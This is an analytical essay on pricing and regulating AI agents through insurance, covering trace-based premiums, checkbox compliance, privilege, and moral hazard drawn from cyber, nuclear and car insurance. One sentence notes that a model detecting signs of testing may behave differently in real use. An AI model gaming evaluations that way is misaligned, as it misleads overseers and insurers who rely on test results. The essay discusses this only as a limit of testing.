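|---|---|---|
| Severity | $500,000 | AI incidents, similar mistakes by human staff, and red teaming for the worst case |
| Probability | 8 in a million for each large payment | Performance evaluations, until there are enough claims |
| Usage | 2,500 large payments a year | Records from the developer, model provider or bank |
| System features | 1 without approval, 0.25 with it | Tests of the safeguard and underwriters' judgment |
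| Sector | 1.2 for financial work | Claims and regulatory penalties in that sector |
| Accumulation | 1.1 | Models of failures that hit many customers at once |
| Expenses and profit | 40% of the premium | The insurer's own accounts |

The approval step costs $5,000 and lowers the premium from $22,000 to $5,500, so the firm would adopt it. But if the insurer believed that approval prevented only 20% of losses, it would cut the premium by just $4,400, and the firm wouldn't adopt the step. The discount covers the cost of the step only if the insurer believes it prevents at least 23% of losses.

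Severity is probably the easiest number to find. A client loses the same $500,000 whether a person or an agent pays the wrong supplier, so insurers can estimate severity from their existing claims against bookkeepers. Red teaming can show how large a loss might get, for example by testing whether a forged invoice could make the agent empty an account.

Usage is also fairly easy to measure if someone shares the records. Insurers often rely on revenue or headcount instead, but two firms with the same revenue may use agents very differently. AIUC's partners have found that usage typically jumps when a company moves from a pilot to everyday use. An insurer that charged by usage would notice the jump, and light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones.

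The adjustment for system features matters most for safety but has the least data. Trout and colleagues compare it to insurance in fire-prone areas, where underwriters consider the slope of the land, the prevailing wind and how close the brush is to the house. They also point to a schedule that scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can put out fires. Property insurers use it to set premiums, and it descends from a schedule published in 1915. Nobody has an equivalent for agents, so at first an underwriter would have to guess how many points to give an agent for running in a sandbox.

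An insurer also risks counting the same thing twice. If an evaluator tests the agent with its filters on, the failure rate already reflects the filters, so a further discount for them would make the premium too low. Similarly, if the severity figure comes from financial claims, the surcharge for financial work may count some of that severity again.

The accumulation factor covers the chance that one fault causes claims under many policies. Trout and colleagues consider this the most uncertain part of the premium, though they think the risk is low for now or manageable through exclusions.

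### From a failed test to a claim

Trout and colleagues call test results "quasi-actuarial data", meaning that they can stand in for claims. Unlike claims, tests measure the current state of the system the customer is running. But a failed test isn't a loss, so the insurer needs other information to estimate losses from test results.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent picks the wrong supplier on one in 1,000 test invoices where two suppliers have similar names. If one in 20 of the firm's 2,500 large payments a year involves similar names, the firm can expect 0.125 wrong payments a year. If the bank recovers the money five times out of six, the chance of a lasting loss is about 2% a year. Only the agent's error rate comes from the test. If the bank recovered the money only four times out of six, the risk would double even though the agent made no more mistakes.

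Researchers who simulate AI insurance have to fill the same gap with assumptions. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) converts losses on an agent's tasks into losses on a firm's balance sheet with a scale factor of 3.35. The simulated premiums depend on that assumption.

More test failures can even indicate a safer agent. In coding, Xu and colleagues found that agents taking more risky actions were more likely to fail. In a small customer-service test, this relationship could reverse, because an agent that did very little might have failed when a policy stopped it from helping. An insurer that applied a pricing formula based on coding tests to customer service could therefore charge the most for the safest agents. Good test results also don't guarantee a low claim rate, because a model that detects signs of testing may behave differently in real use.

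Tests are more useful for pricing a safeguard than for setting the whole premium. A discount depends on how much the safeguard reduces losses, and many of the unknown numbers are the same with and without it. If an approver catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 51%. Even at that rate, the approval step would be worth $11,220 off the $22,000 premium, more than twice what it costs. If the planted errors resemble real ones, the insurer can justify a worthwhile discount before it has any claims data.

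### Pricing from the record of each run

Xu and colleagues instead start from the record, or "trace", that an agent leaves of each task. The same agent can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a live financial system, so they estimate the expected loss from each combination of customer, task and trace:

1. Software sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing, moving money and deleting.
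2. It scores each action for how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how clearly a log could link it to a loss. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score. Reading a file gets 0 and so adds no risk, while a completed financial transaction gets 0.9 for irreversibility and a permanent deletion gets 1.
3. The run's overall score gives 60% weight to the average action and 40% to the most dangerous ones.
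4. A formula converts this score into a probability of failure.
5. The software multiplies that probability by what the customer could lose, then adjusts for the deductible, the limit and how hard the loss would be to prove.

In the paper's worked example, a coding agent repairs some date-handling software and then changes a live database without a trial run. Eight of its ten actions score zero for risk. The database change scores 0.621 and accounts for nearly all the risk, giving a 22% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The insurer adds 5% of that figure, $50 for administration, and 30% of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which brings the premium to $12,324. No sensible customer would pay that to insure one job, so the example is useful mainly for showing how the premium is calculated.

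In 25,000 simulated runs, a single price for every customer differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, while prices based on traces differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

These amounts depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. A financial run has a 15% chance of failing and loses $501,000 on average when it does, so its expected loss is about $75,000. Losses of that size would bankrupt a bookkeeping firm within days. The simulation also generated each action's scores by adding a little random noise to the run's true risk, so the traces already contained most of the information needed to estimate that risk. Finally, the method priced each run using that run's own trace. An insurer setting a premium in January has only last year's traces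 and must rely on this year's runs being similar.

Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real runs, all by coding agents, and assigned each a customer type. They then priced each type using a formula fitted only to the other types. The average error fell from $4,067 to $271 for the coding group and from $6,080 to $1,890 for the financial group. But the financial group consisted of 41 coding runs with a financial customer's assets attached, so its result provides little evidence about agents that move money.

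Xu and colleagues also calculated the losses with rules instead of using real ones, and they used 31 public cases to check that the amounts were plausible. An expert reviewed 300 of the runs and left 295 of the suggested labels unchanged. In the final review, the reasoning behind the loss was fully endorsed in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed in the rest. Xu and colleagues say their results can help compare ways of pricing but can't supply actual rates.

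They also found that accurate prices alone did nothing to reduce the worst losses. Those losses fell by 72% on the real runs only when the score was also used to trigger a review or other precaution. A precaution was triggered whenever its expected saving exceeded its cost, which happened in 19% of runs. However, customers in this comparison can't respond to a high premium by adding safeguards, which is what supporters of insurance hope they will do. The 72% figure also assumes that each precaution prevents a set share of the loss, and reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would prevent much less.

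The paper's result on how many runs an insurer needs may be more useful to insurers than its dollar figures. Traces improve prices only if customers using the same product have different expected losses. The number of runs needed to learn those differences rises in proportion to the number of features the insurer tracks, and roughly quadruples if the variation the traces reveal is half as large. An insurer therefore needs fewer runs to price agents with narrow roles, because it has fewer features to track.

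### When the careful firms leave

An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones may lose the careful ones. Suppose half of its bookkeeping customers have an approval step and an expected loss of $2,500 a year each, while the other half have no approval step and an expected loss of $10,000. If everyone pays the same price, the insurer must charge at least $6,250 to break even. A careful firm might pay $4,000 for the security of being insured, but not $6,250, so it leaves. The insurer then has only careless customers and must charge at least $10,000.

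Economists call this adverse selection. It also weakens the incentive to be safe, because a remaining customer that adds an approval step still pays $10,000 unless it can prove that it is safer. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, low-risk customers likewise left, and the single price rose towards the cost of covering financial work.

Trout and colleagues expect the problem to be serious for agents, because products that look alike can have very different safeguards. They cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models and found that the results varied widely, even though the models were similarly capable and about the same age.

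But adverse selection requires firms to know their own risk, and one argument for insurance is that they often don't. An overconfident firm with no approval step may also think $6,250 is too much and leave. If careful and careless firms leave at similar rates, the average risk of those who stay won't change much. The simulation doesn't show whether this is more likely than adverse selection, because it assumes that customers know when they are overpaying.

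Careful firms can also identify themselves. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers charge less to customers who share their test results. The firms with the best results would probably share them first. The insurer would then have reason to raise the price for everyone else, which would encourage the next-best firms to share theirs. This could work without the insurer inspecting every customer, as long as the tests predict losses and cost less than the discount.

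### What nuclear insurers managed with little data

Nuclear insurers had to set prices when there had been almost no serious accidents. Their premiums implied about one serious incident, meaning damage to a reactor's core, in every 400 years of operating a reactor. Trout takes this figure from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Rasmussen Report, which the government commissioned in the 1970s, put the rate at one in 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, that is the difference between an accident every four years and one every 200 years. Trout reports that a 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

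This is good evidence that insurers can judge a rare risk better than official experts do, but weaker evidence that they can price it precisely. A premium covers expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty as well as expected claims. If those other items made up a third of the premium and a calculation counted them as expected claims, an insurer's true estimate of one in 600 would look like one in 400. Insurers also had reason to err on the high side, since they would lose money if they guessed too low.

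An accurate average also isn't enough for an insurer to work out what a particular safeguard is worth. Nuclear insurers made some progress on this. Trout notes that the rating their engineers give each plant, which can raise its premium, correlates with official safety reports and with the industry's safety index. But those engineers inspect a small number of plants that change slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for agents. AI insurers will get feedback much sooner but have less time to use what they learn.

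### Why an insurer might not try

An insurer that could price safeguards accurately might still not find it worthwhile. Suppose it has 1,000 customers and spends $2 million on tests to find out how much approval steps reduce claims. It has to recover $2,000 from each customer. A rival that didn't pay for the tests can see which firms get the discount, offer them the same one and charge up to $2,000 less. The same problem discourages insurers from investing in safety advice.

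An insurer can also make money without knowing which safeguards work. Cyber insurers rely heavily on simple measures such as a company's size and sector, and Trout thinks similar measures could keep AI insurers' claims in line with their premiums. In the earlier example, an insurer that charges everyone $6,250 plus its costs will cover its claims as long as the mix of customers stays the same. Its prices would be accurate on average but would give no customer a reason to install an approval step.

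Insurers in a new market usually sell policies with low limits, wait for claims and adjust prices later. Underpricing to win market share also brings in claims data faster. Insurers may eventually learn what safeguards are worth this way, but by then their customers will probably be using different AI agents.

An insurer that keeps its findings secret can use them to pick the best customers, which gives it some reason to do the research. Trout and colleagues argue that this advantage will fade within months as agents change, so insurers should pool their data instead. But a short-lived advantage also makes the research less profitable. Pooling would spread the cost, and US competition law has exemptions that allow it, but insurers don't always use them. Cyber insurers, for example, formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021.

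Insurers that can't price a safeguard can still require it. In reply to Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about pricing, Trout points out that cyber insurers made multi-factor authentication a condition of cover. An insurer only needs to know that a safeguard prevents more harm than it costs for such a condition to make sense. The bookkeeping firm's insurer would need to know that approval prevents at least half of the $10,000 in expected losses, but not whether it prevents 60% or 75%.

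## Compliance on paper and safety in fact

An insurer can require a safeguard and confirm that the firm has it without making the firm any safer. The argument's sixth premise is that the safeguards firms adopt reduce harm, not just claims. This can be false because a firm adopts a safeguard in name only, or because the firm and its insurer find a cheaper way to avoid claims than reducing harm.

### Four doubtful safeguards

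Checkbox compliance means meeting the wording of a requirement without reducing the risk behind it. Security theatre means measures that mainly make people feel safer or make a firm look safe. The two often occur together, but a firm can put on security theatre to impress clients even when it has no requirement to meet.

Neither has to involve fraud, which means saying something the firm knows to be false. A firm can practise checkbox compliance while answering every question truthfully. It is a separate problem when a firm adopts a control in good faith and the control doesn't work. For example, Anthropic and its partner sincerely believed that their test sandbox had no internet connection, and Anthropic changed its procedures after finding the fault. A firm that finds such a fault but leaves it unfixed because the insurer is satisfied is practising checkbox compliance.

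Suppose the bookkeeping firm's approver clicks yes to everything. The firm can still truthfully tell its insurer that a person approves each payment above $50,000. If the manager believes the approver reads the requests, the manager is being honest, but the control is ineffective. If the manager knows the approver doesn't read them and keeps the approver only for the discount, the arrangement is checkbox compliance. If the manager also tells the insurer that the approver compares every account number with past invoices, the manager is committing fraud.

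Logs that nobody reads are harder to classify because the answer depends on why the insurer wanted them. If the insurer only wanted to be able to check afterwards who approved a payment, the logs serve that purpose even if nobody reads them before then. If the insurer wanted someone to notice a wrong payment while the bank could still recall it, unread logs are checkbox compliance.

A sandbox may have a standing exception, a permanent opening that lets the agent reach something outside. Some exceptions are sensible, such as the one the bookkeeping agent needs to reach the bank. But an employee might open a path to a file-sharing site for one urgent job and never close it. The firm can still say it uses a sandbox, and whether that answer is misleading depends on how precisely the insurer asked.

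The purest case of checkbox compliance is a policy document that a firm writes for its insurer and then files away. Even that document may do some good, for example if an employee later cites it when refusing to switch off an agent's approval step.

### Fewer claims without fewer accidents

A liability insurer pays when its policyholder owes money, not whenever someone suffers a loss. Trout writes that liability insurers can therefore cut claims by reducing harm or by legal manoeuvring, and that we should expect them to manoeuvre when it is cheaper. He considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. For instance, a firm that destroys records of its own negligence reduces its liability without preventing any accidents.

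Legal drafting can also make a real safeguard not worth buying for the firm and its insurer. In the original bookkeeping example, the firm has a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000 of a client's money, and a $5,000 approval step prevents $7,500 of expected loss. Suppose the insurer instead pays its lawyer $1,000 to draft a contract clause that limits what the firm owes a client to $50,000. Ignoring the deductible, expected claims fall from $10,000 to $1,000 a year, a bigger reduction than the approval step would achieve, and the clients bear the other $9,000. The approval step would then save the firm and its insurer only $750 a year between them, so neither has a financial reason to pay for it.

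Clients who read the clause might demand lower fees or go elsewhere, which would restore some of the incentive. Legal defence doesn't always harm a victim, since some claims are unfounded. But an insurer's accounts look the same whether it has defeated an unfounded claim, defeated a valid one or prevented an accident.

### What insurers teach employers

Employment practices insurance covers employers when workers sue over discrimination, harassment or wrongful dismissal. Talesh (2015), in *Legal Intermediaries*, examined what the people who sell it tell employers about the law. Over two years he attended four national conferences, where he interviewed 29 people for five to thirty minutes each. He also analysed insurance policies, industry guides, loss prevention manuals and four webinars.

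Much of the advice was meant to make claims easier to defend. Employers often give a struggling worker a formal improvement plan, which sets goals and warns of the consequences of missing them. Conference speakers discouraged these plans for workers whom the employer might dismiss, especially any who had complained, because jurors think the plans set someone up to be fired. In 2013, the US Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a supervisor in harassment cases. Speakers responded by advising employers to have fewer supervisors and to avoid sending many employees to training that might imply they were supervisors. Employers who followed this advice might pay less in damages but also train fewer of their staff.

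Insurers also offered an online tool that let employers produce a complete set of policies by clicking and dragging provisions into a staff handbook, without drafting any themselves.

Talesh found some services that seem more useful. Many insurers provide a free legal hotline, and an employer who calls before cutting someone's hours may avoid breaking the law. He concluded that the insurance could improve compliance in some ways and merely make claims easier to defend against in others. He had no data on how employers actually behaved, or on whether discrimination rose or fell. Meyers and Hersch (2021), in *Employment Practices Liability Insurance and Ex Post Moral Hazard*, examined the nature of employment claims and the features of the market, and concluded that for the most part this insurance poses little or no threat to the law's goals. Talesh's study therefore shows that insurers give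 some advice that protects the policyholder and not the victim, but it doesn't show that this advice outweighs the rest of what they offer.

An AI insurer could easily give similar advice. Its lawyers might tell the bookkeeping firm not to measure how many errors its approver misses, because a client could use a bad score to prove negligence.

### Reports that nobody writes

The evidence from cyber insurance is more troubling because it concerns what firms learn from their accidents. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied the effects of legal privilege, drawing on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of court, and a related rule protects material prepared in expectation of a lawsuit. After a cyberattack, a company's lawyers often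 hire the forensic investigators themselves, hoping these protections will cover the findings.

The researchers found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's security. The lawyers also restricted direct contact between investigators and the client, insisted on investigators who didn't know the client's network, and limited which employees could see the conclusions. They increasingly told investigators not to write a final report. These practices make it harder for a company to fix whatever let the attackers in, though we can't tell from the interviews how many later attacks resulted.

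Insurers helped create this arrangement. Schwarcz and his co-authors explain that the first breaches companies had to report publicly usually involved stolen personal data, and that legal fees and settlements were often among the largest costs, so insurers brought lawyers in early. The practice then extended to ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, even though these led to fewer lawsuits.

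Lawyers often refuse to share written findings with insurers because disclosure could forfeit the findings' legal protection, so insurers struggle to learn which security measures work. An insurer in this position saves money on the current claim but loses the information it needs to price safeguards.

Even a careful legal strategy may fail to keep a report secret. Capital One hired a law firm the day after discovering a 2019 breach that exposed the data of 100 million customers. The security company Mandiant investigated at the law firm's direction and wrote a report on which defences had failed and what the bank should do. Schwarcz and his co-authors use the 2020 court case that followed to illustrate how uncertain the legal protection for such reports is, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer that no report be written.

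Trout and colleagues see no reason to think AI will be immune. If the bookkeeping agent pays the wrong supplier, the most useful document would explain whether the model, the supplier list or the approver was at fault, but the client's lawyer would also want to read that document most.

### A yes on the form

In March 2022, International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. ICS answered yes when asked on the form whether it required multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for "administrative or privileged access". The policy began in April, and a ransomware attack hit the company in May.

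After investigating, Travelers alleged that ICS had used multi-factor authentication to protect its firewall, but not its servers or anything else (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers refused the claim and then sued to void the $1 million policy.

ICS may have lied, misunderstood the question, or thought that protecting the firewall was enough to answer yes. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* suggested that Travelers might have struggled to win the argument. No court decided it. Insurance Journal reported that in August the two sides agreed to treat the policy as void from the beginning, with each paying its own legal costs.

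The dispute did nothing to prevent the attack. ICS had already told Travelers that hackers broke into its systems in December 2020 using an administrator's username and password, the kind of intrusion that multi-factor authentication guards against. ICS said it had since improved its security. If Travelers had checked the servers in March, it might have found the gap about two months before the attack.

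Voiding a policy can also hurt people who had no part in the false answer. If the bookkeeping firm loses its cover and can't raise $500,000, its client goes unpaid. In *Cyber Insurer Seeks to Void Data Breach Coverage Because of Purported Misstatements*, Buchanan discusses a similar dispute between the insurer Columbia and Cottage Health, whose policy also excluded losses from failing to follow minimum required practices. He suggests that such policies could let the insurer rescind only for intentional misstatements about material facts. This would protect firms that make honest mistakes, but give firms less reason to check their answers.

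### Safer firms or more careful forms

A firm that fears a refused claim can install the missing safeguard, or it can tell the insurer that it doesn't have it. *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, a 2025 book by Talesh based on seventy interviews and eight industry conferences, describes a company that took the second option. Its head of information security found that a colleague had wrongly told the insurer that the company had measures such as a written security plan and yearly risk assessments. The security head corrected the answers to avoid endangering a future claim, and warned the finance chief to expect a higher premium. The insurer asked no questions and renewed the policy at a lower premium.

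The fear of a refused claim made this company more honest, but the insurer gave it no reason to write the missing plan. If answering no costs the bookkeeping firm a $7,125 discount, it will spend $5,000 on an approver so that it can truthfully answer yes. If the insurer charges the same for either answer, the firm will answer no and save the $5,000. Refusing claims therefore makes firms safer only when honestly answering no is expensive.

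The threat also does little for firms that don't know their answers are wrong. It may lead an executive to ask the technical staff before signing, which will probably uncover real gaps in some cases. But a vague question still allows a convenient answer. "Does a person approve large payments?" is much easier to satisfy on paper than "Can the agent send more than $50,000 without a person's approval, by any route?"

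### Making paper compliance harder

An insurer can ask how well a safeguard works instead of whether it exists. Trout and colleagues liken this to asking how quickly a car stops instead of whether it has brakes. For an agent, the insurer can count how many standard attacks get past its safeguards. Of the four AI standards and frameworks that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC's own AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires reliability testing but sets no passing score.

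Developers can still tune an agent to pass a test they know is coming, so the tests have to change. An insurer could also profit from certification even if the standard prevented few accidents. Trout and colleagues expect the documents behind a good certification to help insurers defend policyholders in court, whether or not the certificate itself persuades a judge. They oppose giving certified firms blanket immunity from lawsuits, which would make a certificate valuable to firms even if it did little for safety.

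Unannounced drills are harder to prepare for. Planted errors can test an approver, and an insurer could try something similar on the other three safeguards:

- Add a suspicious payment to the logs and time how long it takes someone to ask about it.
- Try to send a dummy client file out through each of the sandbox's exceptions.
- Ask whoever is on duty to stop the agent in the way the policy document prescribes.

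Trout and colleagues also recommend chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault and watch how a complex system responds. A tester might corrupt the output of the agent that maintains the supplier list, then see whether the payment agent or a person catches the error before any money is sent.

Firms may not welcome such tests. More than one risk manager told Talesh that fewer than 10% of cyber insurance buyers use the preventive services that come with their policies. One reason was that buyers feared the insurer would use what it learned against them when they made a claim. An insurer could promise to use drill results only for repairs and renewal terms, but an injured client's lawyer might still demand the results in court.

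Incident reports have the same problem. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured report before they settle a major claim. The report would cover the technical failure, the circumstances and the company's own decisions, such as whether it ignored warnings from testing. The bookkeeping firm would risk losing its $475,000 payment if it refused to write one. But the insurer has a reason not to ask for the report, because it might also have to pay any other clients who used it to sue.

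A change in the law could remove that conflict. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the material from an incident investigation confidential whether or not a lawyer is involved, but requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Investigators could then write frankly to the engineers, and outsiders would still learn the main facts.

Trout favours clearer and stricter liability, which leaves less room for legal argument. Under ordinary negligence law, a firm can avoid paying if it persuades a court that it took reasonable care, so a file of written policies has value even if nobody follows them. Suppose the bookkeeping firm would have to pay for 80% of its mistakes without such a file and 40% with it. Without the file, the approval step cuts expected liability by $6,000 a year, which justifies its $5,000 cost. With the file, the step saves only $3,000, so the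 firm won't adopt it. Under strict liability, the file is no defence and the step saves the full $7,500.

Under strict liability, the firm could still rely on a contract clause that limits what it owes, unless the law overrides such clauses. It would also have more reason to hide that its agent caused a loss, since proving that it had been careful would no longer help.

### When a crude requirement is enough

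Supporters can reply that many firms are so poorly protected that even a crude checklist would help them. Talesh cites a January 2021 report by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, on recent attacks against cloud services. The victims had often skipped basic steps such as enforcing multi-factor authentication or training staff to recognise fraudulent emails. Such a firm might become safer by adopting the minimum requirements on an insurance form, whatever its motives.

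This reply is strongest for safeguards that work without anyone's attention. Once a firm turns on multi-factor authentication for its servers, a thief with a stolen password faces the same obstacle whether the firm cares about security or only wanted the insurance. A payment limit enforced by the bank works the same way. An approver's effectiveness depends much more on the firm's motives. An approver who catches only three errors in twenty would prevent $1,500 of expected loss a year, at a cost of $5,000.

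An insurer that can afford only a questionnaire would therefore do better to ask for bank limits and multi-factor authentication than for human approval or a written policy.

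## Moral hazard and risk compensation

An insurer can persuade a firm to add one safeguard while the cover gives the firm less reason to keep the others. The argument that insurance makes agents safer overall therefore depends on a seventh and final premise, that insurers prompt more care than the cover discourages.

### What moral hazard is and is not

*Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) divides moral hazard into two kinds. Ex ante moral hazard happens before a loss, as when an insured bookkeeping firm stops paying someone to approve its agent's payments. Ex post moral hazard happens after a loss. For example, if the agent corrupts the firm's ledgers, the firm might hire the most expensive accountants it can find to rebuild them, because the insurer is paying.

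A simple formula shows how the ex ante kind works. Suppose a firm spends $a$ on care, which leaves it with a probability $p(a)$ of a loss of size $L$. If the firm is uninsured and cares only about its average costs, it chooses the $a$ that minimises

$$a + p(a)L.$$

Now suppose it buys a policy that pays $I$ after a loss, for a premium $r$ that stays the same whatever the firm spends on care. It then minimises

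$$r + a + p(a)(L - I).$$

The larger $I$ is, the less the firm saves by being careful. With full cover, $I$ equals $L$, so the firm saves nothing by being careful and spends nothing on care. But if the insurer could see $a$ and charge exactly the expected claims, $p(a)I$, the firm's total cost would be $a + p(a)L$, the same as if it were uninsured. This is why *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyses the case where the insurer observes the policyholder's care separately from the case where it doesn't.

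In practice, an insurer observes only some of the precautions a policyholder takes. Parra and Winter point out that moral hazard would disappear if a contract could specify every precaution, but no car insurance policy specifies how attentive a driver must be. Similarly, a policy for an AI agent can require an approver but can't dictate how carefully the approver reads each request.

People often confuse moral hazard with several related problems:

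| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | A policyholder takes less care because an insurer will pay | The bookkeeping firm buys cover and lets its approver go |
| Risk compensation | Someone takes more risk because a safeguard makes it seem safer, with or without insurance | The firm adds an approval step, then lets the agent draw on clients' savings accounts |
| Adverse selection | Riskier firms are keener to buy insurance | A firm that has never had an approver buys the largest policy it can find |
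| Reliance on government rescue | A firm takes less care because it expects the state to pay | A developer whose agent runs payroll for thousands of hospitals cuts back on testing because it expects a bailout |
| Encouragement of outsiders | Someone else does more harm because an insurer can pay | A criminal takes control of the agent, finds the firm's policy and demands a ransom equal to its limit |

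Parra and Winter distinguish moral hazard from adverse selection by timing. With adverse selection, the firm knows something about its own risk that the insurer doesn't when they sign the contract. With moral hazard, both know the same things at that point, but the insurer can't see what the firm does later. Testing an agent before selling a policy therefore helps with adverse selection but can't stop the firm from removing its approver a month later.

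Trout calls reliance on government rescue "charity hazard". It arises because a government can't credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help.

Liability insurance can also change how people other than the policyholder behave. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, distinguishes hazards that come from policyholders, claimants, the courts and underwriters. A bookkeeping firm's client might exaggerate its loss because it knows the firm is insured. An underwriter whose bonus depends on this year's sales might charge too little to cover a risky agent and leave a successor to deal with the claims.

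### The invoice agent with and without cover

The larger bookkeeping firm described earlier has an agent with a 4% chance each year of causing a client a $1 million loss. Human approval would cost $20,000 a year and reduce the chance to 1%. If the firm is uninsured and can afford such a loss, approval saves it $30,000 a year in expected losses, so it pays for the approval.

As shown earlier, if the firm has full cover and the insurer offers a 25% discount for taking the safety step, the step saves the firm only $16,667, so the firm doesn't pay for it. Despite the discount on offer, the firm is four times as likely to cause the loss as it would be without insurance.

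A deductible can solve this. If the firm pays the first $300,000 of any loss, the insurer's expected claims fall and the full premium drops from $66,667 to $46,667. The 25% discount is then worth about $11,667. Approval also cuts the firm's expected share of losses from $12,000 to $3,000, saving another $9,000. The total saving is about $20,667, so the firm is again willing to pay for approval.

At this discount, the deductible has to be at least $250,000 to make approval worthwhile. Without a discount, it would have to be about $667,000, and the policy would cover only a third of the loss. The firm bought insurance to avoid large losses, so it may not want either policy. A contract that leaves more risk with the policyholder encourages more care but provides less protection. According to Parra and Winter, economists have known about this trade-off since Kenneth Arrow's work in 1963.

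The best way to share the risk depends on what the safeguard does. Parra and Winter report that a deductible works best when care affects only the chance of an accident. If care affects only the size of the loss, the insurer should cover small losses in full and leave part of the large ones to the policyholder.

A daily payment limit on an agent is a safeguard that reduces the size of a loss. Suppose the limit would cut a loss from $1 million to $400,000. With a $300,000 deductible, the firm pays $300,000 in either case, so the limit doesn't reduce its share. If the policy instead covered the first $300,000 in full and 80% of the rest, the limit would cut the firm's share from $140,000 to $20,000. Agents need safeguards that limit losses as well as ones that prevent them, which is a reason for insurers to use coinsurance, where the firm pays some share of every loss.

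### The net regulatory effect

Trout models insurance as one of several forces that raise or lower a firm's level of care. He starts with an ideal firm that is rational, fully informed and subject to courts that work properly. It spends on precautions up to the point where another dollar would prevent only a dollar of harm. He then makes the model more realistic in three steps:

1. Background distortions move the firm away from this level, usually towards too little care. For example, managers may be overconfident, or the firm may be too poor to pay for the harm it causes.
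2. Insurance reduces care further through moral hazard. The size of this effect depends mainly on the policy's limit.
3. The insurer's efforts increase care. They include deductibles, risk-based premiums, monitoring, coverage conditions and safety research.

If the third step adds more care than the second removes, insurance has a net regulatory effect. Otherwise, moral hazard leaves the firm less careful than it was without insurance.

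The informed, solvent bookkeeping firm pays for approval when uninsured, so an insurer has no distortions to correct. Full cover with a 25% discount raises the firm's expected harm from $10,000 to $40,000 a year. The $300,000 deductible brings it back to $10,000, the lowest level this insurer can achieve with the approval step.

Financial trouble seems likely to distort AI start-ups' decisions about safety. Trout cites studies in which firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. A developer that will run out of money in six months unless sales improve has little reason to spend on preventing an accident that probably won't happen before then. A premium due now could give it more reason to care about preventing accidents, although it would also bring the developer closer to bankruptcy.

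Accurate premiums can't correct every distorted incentive. Suppose a developer neglects safety because reaching the market first is worth more to it than avoiding accidents. Trout notes that a premium equal to the developer's expected losses would leave it with the same choice. The insurer could change the outcome only by taking action itself, such as paying for safety research or enforcing a safety code.

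### What car insurance did to driving

Trout argues that moral hazard is usually worse when a policy covers harm to others, because insurance doesn't remove people's reasons to protect themselves. Drivers are a mixed case because they can hurt other people but can also die in the same crash. If insurance makes even drivers less careful, it could have a larger effect on a firm whose agent puts only a client's money at risk.

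*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) covers all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made car insurance compulsory. It uses a method called instrumental variables to isolate the changes in insurance that the new laws caused. Simply comparing states with many and few insured drivers could be misleading, because people may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous.

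In the 2003 version of the study, Cohen and Dehejia estimated that the laws cut the share of drivers without insurance by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%, and that each one-point fall in that share increased traffic deaths by about 2%. *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, suggests that insured drivers may drive slightly faster, wear seat belts less, buy older cars without air bags, or drive more.

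Together, the two estimates imply that the laws raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimated this effect directly, they got unclear results that changed sign depending on the method. They suggest that people who remained uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law.

The 2% estimate also seems very large. If the newly insured people had been average drivers, they would have had to become three times as deadly to raise total deaths that much. Cohen and Dehejia think these drivers were probably riskier than average, so a smaller change would have been enough. The study is reasonable evidence that insurance made some drivers less careful, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

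Larger policies may make moral hazard worse. *On the Road Again* found that, between 1982 and 2006, US states had higher traffic death rates when they required drivers to buy more cover. This fits Trout's view that moral hazard increases with the policy limit.

Other evidence suggests that insurers can restore some of the lost care by monitoring their customers. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a US car insurer that offered new customers a discount for plugging a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and drivers with good results got lower premiums later. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016.

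Safe drivers may be more willing to accept a tracker, which could make monitoring look more effective than it is. Jin and Vasserman therefore compared each driver's claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored drivers to account for other changes over time. Drivers were 30% safer on average while they were monitored. This explained 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and the rest was because safer drivers had chosen monitoring. Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) also found that people drove more safely after switching to insurance priced on sensor data.

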